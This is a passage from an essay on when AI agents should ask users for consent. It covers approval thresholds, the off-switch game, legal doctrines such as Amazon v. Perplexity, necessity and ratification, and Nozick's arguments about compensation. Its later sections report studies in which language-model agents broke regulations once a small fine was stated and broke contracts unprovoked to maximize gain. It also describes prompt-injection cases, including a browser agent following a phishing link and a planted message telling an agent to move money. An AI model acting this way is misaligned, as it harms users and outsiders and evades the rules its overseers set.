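The expected value of acting is 1.0 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), and the expected values of asking and doing nothing are calculated the same way. With these invented numbers, doing nothing is best when *p* is below 17%, asking is best between 17% and 87.5%, and acting is best above that. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should act when *p* is above 57% and do nothing when it is below.

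The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so it should act at a lower probability. LookOut had default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves.

The same method gives thresholds for the $200 loss. Suppose a good action is worth $10, asking still costs $1, and the reviewer never refuses a good action. The table shows the best option for each probability that the action is wrong.

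| Case | Act alone | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be undone, attentive reviewer | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 30% | Above 30% |
| Nothing can be undone, habitual reviewer | Below 3.7% | 3.7% to 4.9% | Above 4.9% |
| 90% can be undone for $5, attentive reviewer | Below 4.4% | 4.4% to 72% | Above 72% |
| 90% can be undone for $5, habitual reviewer | Below 29% | Never | Above 29% |

When the reviewer is attentive, many risky actions are worth proposing. With a habitual reviewer, asking is almost never the best choice, so the agent should usually either act alone or leave the task to the user.

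### What a question costs

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reasoning to agents built on language models. The agent lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then considers the possible answers to a question and calculates how much better its final choice would be, on average, if it knew the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

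The researchers decided for themselves how much of a burden a question is. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that burden in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They count each question as one unit of attention, then add as much as one more unit if it is hard to read and as much as another if it wasn't worth asking. An AI model judges both. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their view of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time, excluding ties.

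Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on simulated customers in four customer-service settings, scoring both reward and attention cost from 0 to 100.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| A version of Dong and colleagues' rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| At most one to three questions (average) | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| The same limit, with a check for questions the agent could answer itself | 43.9 | 12.0 |

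The rule that weighs each question did slightly worse than no limit on both measures, presumably because the models estimated the value of their questions badly. A crude cap more than halved the attention that questions took from users. It is better than no limit for users who value a point of attention at more than about 0.3 points of reward. These results mainly concern questions about what the user wants. Confirmations that the shop or airline required didn't count towards the limit, so the study doesn't show that a provider could safely ration requests to approve payments.

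A prompt may also make later prompts less useful. If a command has a 2% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, a prompt prevents $6.80 of harm on average when users catch 17% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. It prevents only $2.00 at the 5% rate they showed after 50 or more prompts. If the earlier prompts caused the whole decline, asking about 50 harmless commands takes up the user's time and also makes the user less likely to catch a harmful command later.

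A human reviewer adds even less when an automated checker is also in use. In Anthropic's experiment, adding human review to the checker would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At a 2% chance of error, that would prevent about two cents of harm on average for the $200 loss, and the loss would have to be nearly $9,000 before human review was worth $1. People can add much more when an action is wrong for a reason only the user knows.

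### What the reviewer knows

Asking helps only if the reviewer's answer depends on whether the action is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this in a game between a human and a robot that tries to serve her but is uncertain what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

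A robot that decides alone acts if the expected value is positive, so it achieves max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the average over what might be true. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, which achieves E[max(*U*, 0)]. Asking her is therefore worth

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose the action has a 98% chance of gaining $10 and a 2% chance of losing $200. Acting alone is worth $9.80 − $4.00, or $5.80. A rational human would prevent the loss and keep the $9.80, so asking her is worth $4. That equals the harm prevented in the earlier formula when *d* is 100% and nobody can undo the loss. Asking a human who approves everything is worth nothing, even before subtracting the cost of asking, because the result is still worth $5.80.

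The game explains why a robot might leave its off switch working. If the human chooses well, her decision to press it is evidence that the robot's action was bad. The argument fails if the robot is certain what she wants and expects her to choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot less certain than the evidence justifies, because it would defer more but accomplish less.

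To allow for human error, they assume that the human approves an action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>), where a higher *β* means more mistakes. Under this formula, people err mostly when little is at stake and never approve a harmful action more than half the time. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The formula describes someone who weighs the action imperfectly, and many testers probably weren't weighing it at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows, without using this formula, that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot holds.

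Even an attentive human can make the wrong decision if she lacks information the agent has. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this. The grab earns 430 points if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it isn't, and asking loses 100. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she would expect the grab to earn 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points and approve it. Since asking wouldn't change the outcome, the robot grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls.

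If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, she would take the request as a warning and refuse. The robot isn't sure that she would want the grab stopped, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. Tong sets the chance at 50%, and asking then improves the average result by 96 points. An agent that asks before every action loses this benefit, because the operator can't tell a warning from a routine request. The agent can regain some of it by stating the specific danger in its request, for example that a command will change a live database.

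### Mistakes that end everything

These calculations add up gains and losses, which works if later gains can make up for an earlier loss, but not if the loss ends the business. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of surviving each action in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. An agent that takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has about a 37% chance of avoiding it (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

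Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the systems of a business worth $10,000. Each has a 99% chance of earning $150 and a 1% chance of destroying the business along with everything it has earned so far. After 100 changes, the business has a 37% chance of being worth $25,000 and a 63% chance of being worth nothing. Its average final value is about $9,150, less than it started with. One change is worth $148.50 − $100, or $48.50, on average, and multiplying that by 100 gives a gain of $4,850. That estimate is wrong because the business can fail only once, and a late failure destroys more than $10,000.

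An attentive reviewer would raise the chance of survival from 37% to 90%, but one who approves out of habit would raise it only to 42%. A designer could also limit the total risk. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 actions, the agent can accept a risk of only about 0.001% on each, however profitable the action looks.

Plaut and colleagues study whether an agent can learn to avoid ruin without asking for help forever. In their model, the agent faces a long series of situations, and in each it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never finds out how risky an action was. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's while it asks for help in an ever smaller share of situations.

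They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the situations into many small groups, so that advice about one group doesn't help with the others and the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over time these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

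The goal becomes achievable under two main assumptions. First, an action the mentor would choose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar situation as the right action there. Second, the mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known class of rules that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. The agent mostly follows the rule that best fits the mentor's past advice. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

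The first assumption is hard to meet for coding agents, because a command that is harmless on a test database can be disastrous on a live one. The agent needs a measure of similarity that rates those two cases as very different. The guarantee also only makes the agent nearly as safe as its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor approves dangerous commands.

The share of situations in which the agent asks may also fall very slowly. Plaut and colleagues' upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of situations and *n* is the number of features that describe each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million situations is about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten, so with ten features the agent could still be asking most of the time.

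The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also do its job well when its actions permanently change what it can do next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that it can, under similar assumptions, even if it never meets the same situation twice and can't start again. The agent's average results approach the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. To show why the agent needs help, they use the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to good results forever and another to bad results forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, but a mentor may know.

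Often an agent has no mentor to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe, while following the policy brings a limited gain or a loss of any size. They prove that an agent which always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. But caution also has a drawback, because the agent learns nothing from actions it doesn't take. No method can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar. If situations come at random from a fixed mix, though, a cautious agent can eventually do almost as well, on average, as one that always knew when to act. In Liaw and Plaut's method, the agent does nothing when a situation is more unfamiliar than a set limit, which is looser for an agent that will run longer. Within that limit, it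 acts unless the evidence so far shows that acting is harmful. A coding agent running overnight could likewise continue with familiar edits and leave an unfamiliar deletion until someone is awake.

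## Outsiders and emergencies: when the user's consent is not enough or cannot be had

An agent can wait until its user is awake and ask for consent, but the user can only consent to what is theirs to allow. A user can let an agent spend their money and log in to their accounts, but can't give it permission to enter a shop that refuses agents or to use something a neighbour owns. In an emergency, there may also be no time to ask anyone. Courts have dealt with both problems, though mostly in cases about people and ships.

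### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional shopping agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy something. According to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

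Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, and a similar California law. Customer Experience Dive reported that Amazon asked for damages and an injunction.

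A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to succeed against Perplexity. She wrote that Perplexity accesses the customer's account "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Her preliminary injunction, meant to last while the case continued, barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of the store. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there.

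The ruling had a precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that case held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March and vacated it on 4 August. The three judges held that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the customer's own machine, and that the judges accepted a technical account filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The customer was therefore the one accessing the store, with the Assistant's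 help. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using agents. But they limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort (the law of civil wrongs).

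Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The technical details could matter because an agent whose browser runs on the provider's servers might not benefit from the August ruling.

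### A refusal or a price

An injunction would enforce Amazon's refusal under a property rule, while damages would put a price on entering the store under a liability rule.

Suppose each purchase by the Assistant costs Amazon $1 in lost advertising and is worth $3 to Perplexity and its customers. If Amazon could only get damages, Perplexity could help with 10,000 purchases, pay Amazon $10,000, and leave itself and its customers $20,000 better off. If Amazon could get an injunction, it could refuse permission or charge up to $30,000 for it, without having to prove that the purchases cost it anything close to that.

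To get an injunction, Amazon had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment would not repair. Judge Chesney found that it had, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). The appeals court weighed the interests differently and said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". It did not substitute damages for the injunction, and if Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it owes nothing under the CFAA.

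Amazon can still block agents by technical means, and the judges noted that it may "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could therefore sue the customers. A customer who approves a purchase by a banned agent may be breaking their own contract with the shop, even if the agent's provider is not.

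Amazon's main argument is that a business should know when it is dealing with an agent and be free to refuse. Its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), describes a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also says Perplexity's browser, Comet, makes shopping worse for customers. Its letter to Perplexity cited security tests in which Comet followed a link in a phishing email and asked the user for their bank login. When Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September, it compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part.

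Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. On this view, the Assistant is like an employee the customer sends to the shop. Perplexity also argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

The employee comparison explains why the customer's permission matters, but not why it should bind the shop. A shop can usually turn away a customer's assistant, just as it can turn away the customer. Perplexity may well be right about Amazon's motives, but under a property rule an owner doesn't need a good reason to refuse.

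Calabresi and Melamed's argument about the cost of bargaining does little to help Perplexity, because two large companies can negotiate. The argument is stronger for an agent that compares prices at 500 small shops. Even then, a shop could publish its refusal in a form that software can read, and an agent could obey it with almost no effort, though this works only if agents identify themselves.

### Ships in a storm

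Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, so it is not quite an outsider. The law's best-known exceptions to the need for consent concern people with no such agreement. In Ploof v. Putnam (1908), a man sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children was caught in a sudden storm and tied his boat to a private island's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Vermont's Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock, so the owner could be liable for the untying of the boat.

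In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. Minnesota's Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately keeping it where it damaged the dock. A dissenting judge thought that people who run docks for ships accept the risk of storms.

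Together, the cases replace the dock owner's property rule with a liability rule while the storm lasts. The owner may not turn the ship away, but the shipowner pays for the damage. This goes further than excusing someone who had no time to ask, because Putnam's employee was there and refused, and the court held that a threat to life overrode the refusal.

The exception requires a serious danger and covers only what is reasonably needed to escape it. It does not excuse an agent that acts without consent because waiting would mean missing a sale price.

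### Managing an absent person's affairs

Necessity lets people protect themselves, or others, with someone else's property. Civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, has a separate doctrine for helping someone who isn't there to ask. It is called *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for the management of affairs. If a storm tears off a roof while the owner is abroad, a neighbour can have it covered and claim the cost. The details vary by country, but the German and French civil codes broadly require the following:

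- The affair belongs to someone else, and the helper knows it.
- The helper has no instruction from that person and no existing duty to act.
- The helper acts at least partly for that person's benefit.
- The action is useful and fits what the person wants or would presumably want.
- The helper takes proper care and, under the German code, tells the person as soon as possible and waits for a decision unless delay is dangerous.

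A helper who meets these conditions can recover reasonable expenses. In Germany, they can do so even if the attempt fails, and a helper who was averting an immediate danger is liable only for deliberate or grossly negligent harm. A helper who should have realised that the person would object is liable for the resulting damage, even if they were otherwise careful.

A known refusal therefore usually defeats *negotiorum gestio*, whereas necessity can override a refusal. English and American courts are more reluctant to make people pay for help they didn't request. In an 1886 English case, Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Rescue at sea is a long-standing exception.

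### Approval after the fact

In agency law, a person can also approve an unauthorized act after someone has done it on their behalf. This approval, called ratification, has the same effect as authorizing the act beforehand. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires that the actor acted, or claimed to act, for the person who ratifies. That person must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction. Ratification comes too late if the other party has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that binding that party would be unfair.

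A person can ratify a purchase without saying so, for example by knowingly keeping the goods. Silence counts as ratification only if the person knows what happened and their silence reasonably signals agreement, so someone who never opened the notification has not ratified anything. They may still lose a refund by missing the bank's deadline for complaints, but missing it does not count as approving the purchase.

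A provider should therefore not record "no complaint within 30 days" as consent. It usually can't tell whether the user was satisfied, hadn't noticed, or thought $13 wasn't worth disputing.

### A payment cancelled at night

Suppose an agent pays a user's household bills. At 3 a.m., it finds that a $2,400 transfer to an unfamiliar account is due to leave in an hour. It phones the user, who is asleep and doesn't answer, and then cancels the transfer.

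The agent may already have had authority to act. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent's actual authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands as necessary for the task. Someone hired to pay genuine bills could plausibly stop a false one. If the instructions don't cover this, *negotiorum gestio* fits well because the money is the user's, almost anyone would want to stop a theft, and the agent tried to ask first.

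The difficult case is a transfer that is genuine. If cancelling it would cost the user a $100 late fee, and a theft would cost the full $2,400, cancelling has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of fraud is above 4%. But if the transfer was a deposit on a flat and the landlord rents it to someone else the next morning, the loss is much larger. If the bank allows it, pausing the transfer would be better than cancelling it, because the user could release it on waking.

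Ratification depends on what the agent reports. If the agent writes only "I stopped a suspicious payment" and the user replies "thanks", the user has not knowingly approved cancelling the deposit. The agent should report the payee, the amount and the reason for its suspicion, although even fully informed approval would not recover the flat.

Criminals can also invent emergencies. A planted message might tell the agent that thieves are emptying the account and that it must move the money to a "safe" one, a trick that already works on people. A provider could reduce this risk by letting the agent pause payments, but not send money, without consent in an emergency.

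### A neighbour's booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve their building's tennis court for Saturday at ten. A neighbour has already booked it, but the booking system lets any resident cancel any booking. The agent cancels the neighbour's booking and reserves the court for its user.

None of the doctrines justifies cancelling the neighbour's booking. The user could not have authorized it, because the slot belonged to the neighbour. Necessity doesn't cover wanting to play tennis. The agent did not act for the neighbour's benefit, so *negotiorum gestio* doesn't apply. If the user learns what happened and keeps the slot, that may count as ratification, but it would only make the user responsible for the cancellation. The neighbour can forgive it, but their failure to complain is little evidence of forgiveness if they never learned why the booking disappeared.

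The answer could change if the slot were for the building's only car charger and the user had to drive an injured child to hospital. Taking it might then be justified, and under Vincent the user should pay for the neighbour's taxi. In the tennis court case, an offer to pay leaves the harder question of why someone may not simply take a thing and pay for it in full, which the philosopher Robert Nozick raised about compensation in general.

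### Where software fits badly

All three doctrines were made for people and organizations, and lawyers disagree about how far to extend them to software. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant. On that view, software can't be a legal agent. A court might then find nothing to ratify in the cancelled transfer, because the user had in effect cancelled it with their own tool. Some scholars want the law to treat software more like a human agent.

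Desai and Riedl (2026) reject that approach in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. A human agent agrees to serve, and the law can penalize one who oversteps. In one of their examples, an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150 owes the $50 difference. Software hasn't agreed to anything and can't pay, so the user or the provider has to cover the $50.

*Negotiorum gestio* has a similar gap, because it requires someone who intends to help. The provider is the most likely candidate, but it may have written a general rule for stopping suspicious payments without knowing anything about this user. It also has a contract with the user, which would probably settle most disputes before a court reached the doctrine. A provider that wants its agent to act in emergencies would do better to describe those emergencies in the contract and get the user's consent in advance.

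That solution isn't available for outsiders, who have no contract to amend. Desai and Riedl suggest using agency law as a list of harms to prevent, partly through the interfaces that agents use to reach other services. If the booking system lets only the person who made a booking cancel it, the agent can't take the neighbour's slot, but it can still message the neighbour to ask for it.

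## Why full payment may not replace consent

In the tennis court example, an agent cancelled a neighbour's booking so that its user could play. Suppose the user then pays the neighbour exactly enough to make up for the lost game. The neighbour is no worse off and the user has the court, so it isn't obvious what is still wrong. In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid any intrusion on people or their property if the intruder compensates them, and why it should ever allow one they haven't agreed to.

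Nozick calls compensation full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that compensation is easy to collect. Refund claims and insurance disputes show that it often isn't, but the assumption separates the question of consent from the difficulty of collecting.

### Who gets the gain

Say the neighbour would have given up the court for $10 or more, and the user would have paid up to $40. Nozick's first argument then runs as follows:

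1. A deal at any price between $10 and $40 would benefit both of them.
2. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of the fair price within that range, and there is no reason to think one side should always get the whole gain.
3. Full compensation pays the neighbour $10, the least they would have accepted.
4. Taking the court and paying afterwards therefore always gives the whole $30 gain to the taker, which is arbitrary and unfair.

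The taker could instead be made to pay the higher price the two parties would have agreed on, which Nozick calls market compensation. He argues that the best way to discover this price is to let them negotiate.

This argument hardly applies to honest mistakes, such as buying women's size 9 shoes for someone who wears a men's 9, because there is no gain to divide. It matters when a provider profits from not asking. If an agent switches a purchase to a shop that pays its provider a $20 commission, and the user would have accepted the switch for $5, a $5 refund leaves the provider with $15. The same applies if an agent deletes a user's old files to save the provider storage costs. The user is in an even weaker position when an agent discloses their information, because someone whose purchase history has been sold seldom knows what the buyer paid.

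### Fear that payment doesn't remove

Nozick's second argument starts from the observation that people fear some harms even when they expect full compensation. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger told them he might break their arm next month, and would pay them $2,000 if he did, they would spend the month jumping at noises. A warning that somebody might take their car and fully compensate them would not have that effect.

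If the law allowed people to commit assault as long as they compensated their victims afterwards, everyone would fear being attacked. Those who were never attacked would receive nothing for that fear, and no particular attacker could fairly be charged for it because none of them individually caused it. Permitting assaults would therefore cause uncompensated harm even if every victim were paid in full.

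Fear of an injury that will be fully compensated is puzzling, since the injury and the payment together leave the person no worse off by their own reckoning. Nozick replies that people fear the injury itself, whatever they think of the two together. He concedes that people who grew up with such risks might learn to tolerate them, in which case his explanation wouldn't be deep. The argument also fails if having to pay compensation would deter most attacks anyway.

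Few people would dread a wrong purchase with a reliable refund, so it is like the borrowed car. Whether people would dread a deletion depends on what is lost. Few would dread losing a folder that the software can restore, but many would dread losing the only photographs of a dead parent. Disclosure is closest to the broken arm, since Nozick includes humiliation and disgrace among the things people may fear even when they expect to be paid. If an agent might forward a medical letter to an employer, everyone who writes to its user has a reason to share less, including people whose messages are never leaked.

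Small risks can also add up to a frightening one when many people impose them. If a friend's agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of leaking something private about you, the chance over a year is 3.6%. With twenty such friends it is about 52%, and each provider is responsible for only a small part of that risk.

### When nobody can ask

Nozick doesn't conclude from these arguments that every act requires consent, because sometimes the affected person can't be identified or reached, or can be reached only at enormous cost. One of his examples is someone spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Requiring consent in such cases would prevent acts that are well worth doing. It would also be arbitrary to allow an exception when asking is impossible but not when it is extremely expensive.

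Nozick rejects the most efficient rule, which would allow any act that people don't fear whenever getting agreement costs even slightly more than compensating afterwards. He thinks a marginal saving doesn't outweigh three considerations: people mind being used for someone else's purposes, they mind having their plans upset, and the person who acts may turn out to be unable to pay. But he has no rule for how large the benefit must be, and he admits that these considerations don't yet settle which acts should be allowed.

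An agent can almost always reach its own user, so this exception rarely covers purchases or the deletion of the user's files. It applies more often to people outside the arrangement. For example, an agent that prepares a firm's tax return may handle old letters from 3,000 people, many of them untraceable. The agent could not finish the job if it had to ask each of them, and few people worry that an accountant might see their business address.

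In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that every step fails in Nozick's attempt to show that a minimal state can arise without violating anyone's rights. But a person can accept Nozick's points about gain, fear and the difficulty of asking without accepting his conclusion about the state.

### Theft, prices and sanctions

Calabresi and Melamed also defend punishing people who take without asking. A thief could have tried to buy the goods, so the difficulty of bargaining doesn't excuse the theft. If thieves owed only the value of what they took, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing. They therefore want a penalty on top of the value, even if the police caught every thief.

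If skipping an approval gate led only to a refund, the gate would be optional. Suppose a provider earns $10 each time its agent adds an unrequested extra to an order, and one customer in five complains and gets a refund. The provider still keeps an average of $8 per extra. By Nozick's formula for deterrence, it would have to pay more than $40 per complaint, on top of returning the $10, to make the practice unprofitable.

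The legal economist Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A price rises with the amount of harm, whereas a sanction takes effect abruptly when conduct becomes unlawful. According to a summary by the website Living Economics, most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard may matter more than setting the exact penalty. Cooter concludes that officials should use prices when they can measure harm but don't know how people should behave, and sanctions when they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm.

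Charging the provider a price for the harm makes sense when an agent orders the wrong groceries, because the receipt shows most of the loss and the provider can work out how much to spend on preventing such mistakes. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger, a sanction for acting without permission is more suitable, because nobody can put a figure on the harm but it is clear that the agent should have asked.

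### The day-care fine

People sometimes treat a sanction as a price, and an experiment suggests that a small fine can encourage this. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract didn't specify any consequence for lateness.

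After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives averages calculated from the published weekly counts.

| Period | Late pickups per week, centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, other centres |
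|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The usual explanation, described by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra care into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt they were imposing on the teacher now felt they were paying for a service. For comparison, a babysitter would have cost them 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

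Gneezy and Rustichini instead emphasize what parents learned from the fine. Before it, parents who were often late risked an unknown reaction, perhaps even losing their place. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and removing it didn't bring back the uncertainty. This explanation fits the gradual rise in lateness over several weeks, as parents tested how the centres would react. The study covers only ten centres and one small fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

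### Agents that know the cost of a breach

An AI agent can't feel guilt, but it may still treat a stated penalty as a fee. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant was told to watch costs and had to choose a printer toner supplier. A new regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so following the regulation cost an extra $2,400.

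When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always obeyed, and the other two obeyed in 96% and 83% of runs. The researchers then added that an audit was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine was $480, far less than the cost of obeying. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%, as it would if the model were comparing the expected fine with the cost of obeying.

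Five of the twelve models didn't change, and most of the other declines were small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 runs. Softer wording made the effect more common. When the instructions merely reported that a regulation existed, adding the small fine cut Grok 4.1 Fast's rate from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5's from 93% to 40%.

The message about the fine also revealed that enforcement was weak, so some of the decline may reflect the low chance of an audit more than the existence of a fine. The twelve models also don't include the most capable ones of late 2026. Still, the result is a reason to tell an agent "ask before buying" rather than "an unapproved purchase will cost us a refund". Okamoto and colleagues similarly recommend leaving the size of penalties out of the instructions for models that respond this way. Omitting it may not be enough for an agent that can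 look up its provider's refund policy online.

More capable models also break agreements when they profit from it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated eleven-week catering contracts. Each model was told to maximize its own gain and faced a partner that kept its promises unless the model broke the contract first. The models broke the contract unprovoked in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role as customer or supplier. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped supplying food because losing the remaining payments would cost it less than buying the ingredients.

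Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches, so difficulty wasn't the main cause. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether the instructions presented the contract as a constraint or gave maximizing gain as the only goal.

Punishment may also affect agents differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to contribute. Allowing players to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but the agents' contributions fell slightly. A provider therefore can't assume that a sanction that works on employees will work on software. It is more reliable to penalize the provider, which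 can then change the software.

### When damages do better than consent

The best case for paying afterwards doesn't require full information about the loss. In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue that liability rules control harmful side effects such as pollution better than property rules do, even if courts know little about how much harm an activity does.

Similarly, a price-comparison agent's constant queries might slow down small shops' websites. Suppose the harm to a given shop is equally likely to be $60 or $140 a month, and a court knows only the $100 average. The benefit of including that shop is equally likely to be $30 or $130, and only the provider knows which. The two sides can't reach a deal.

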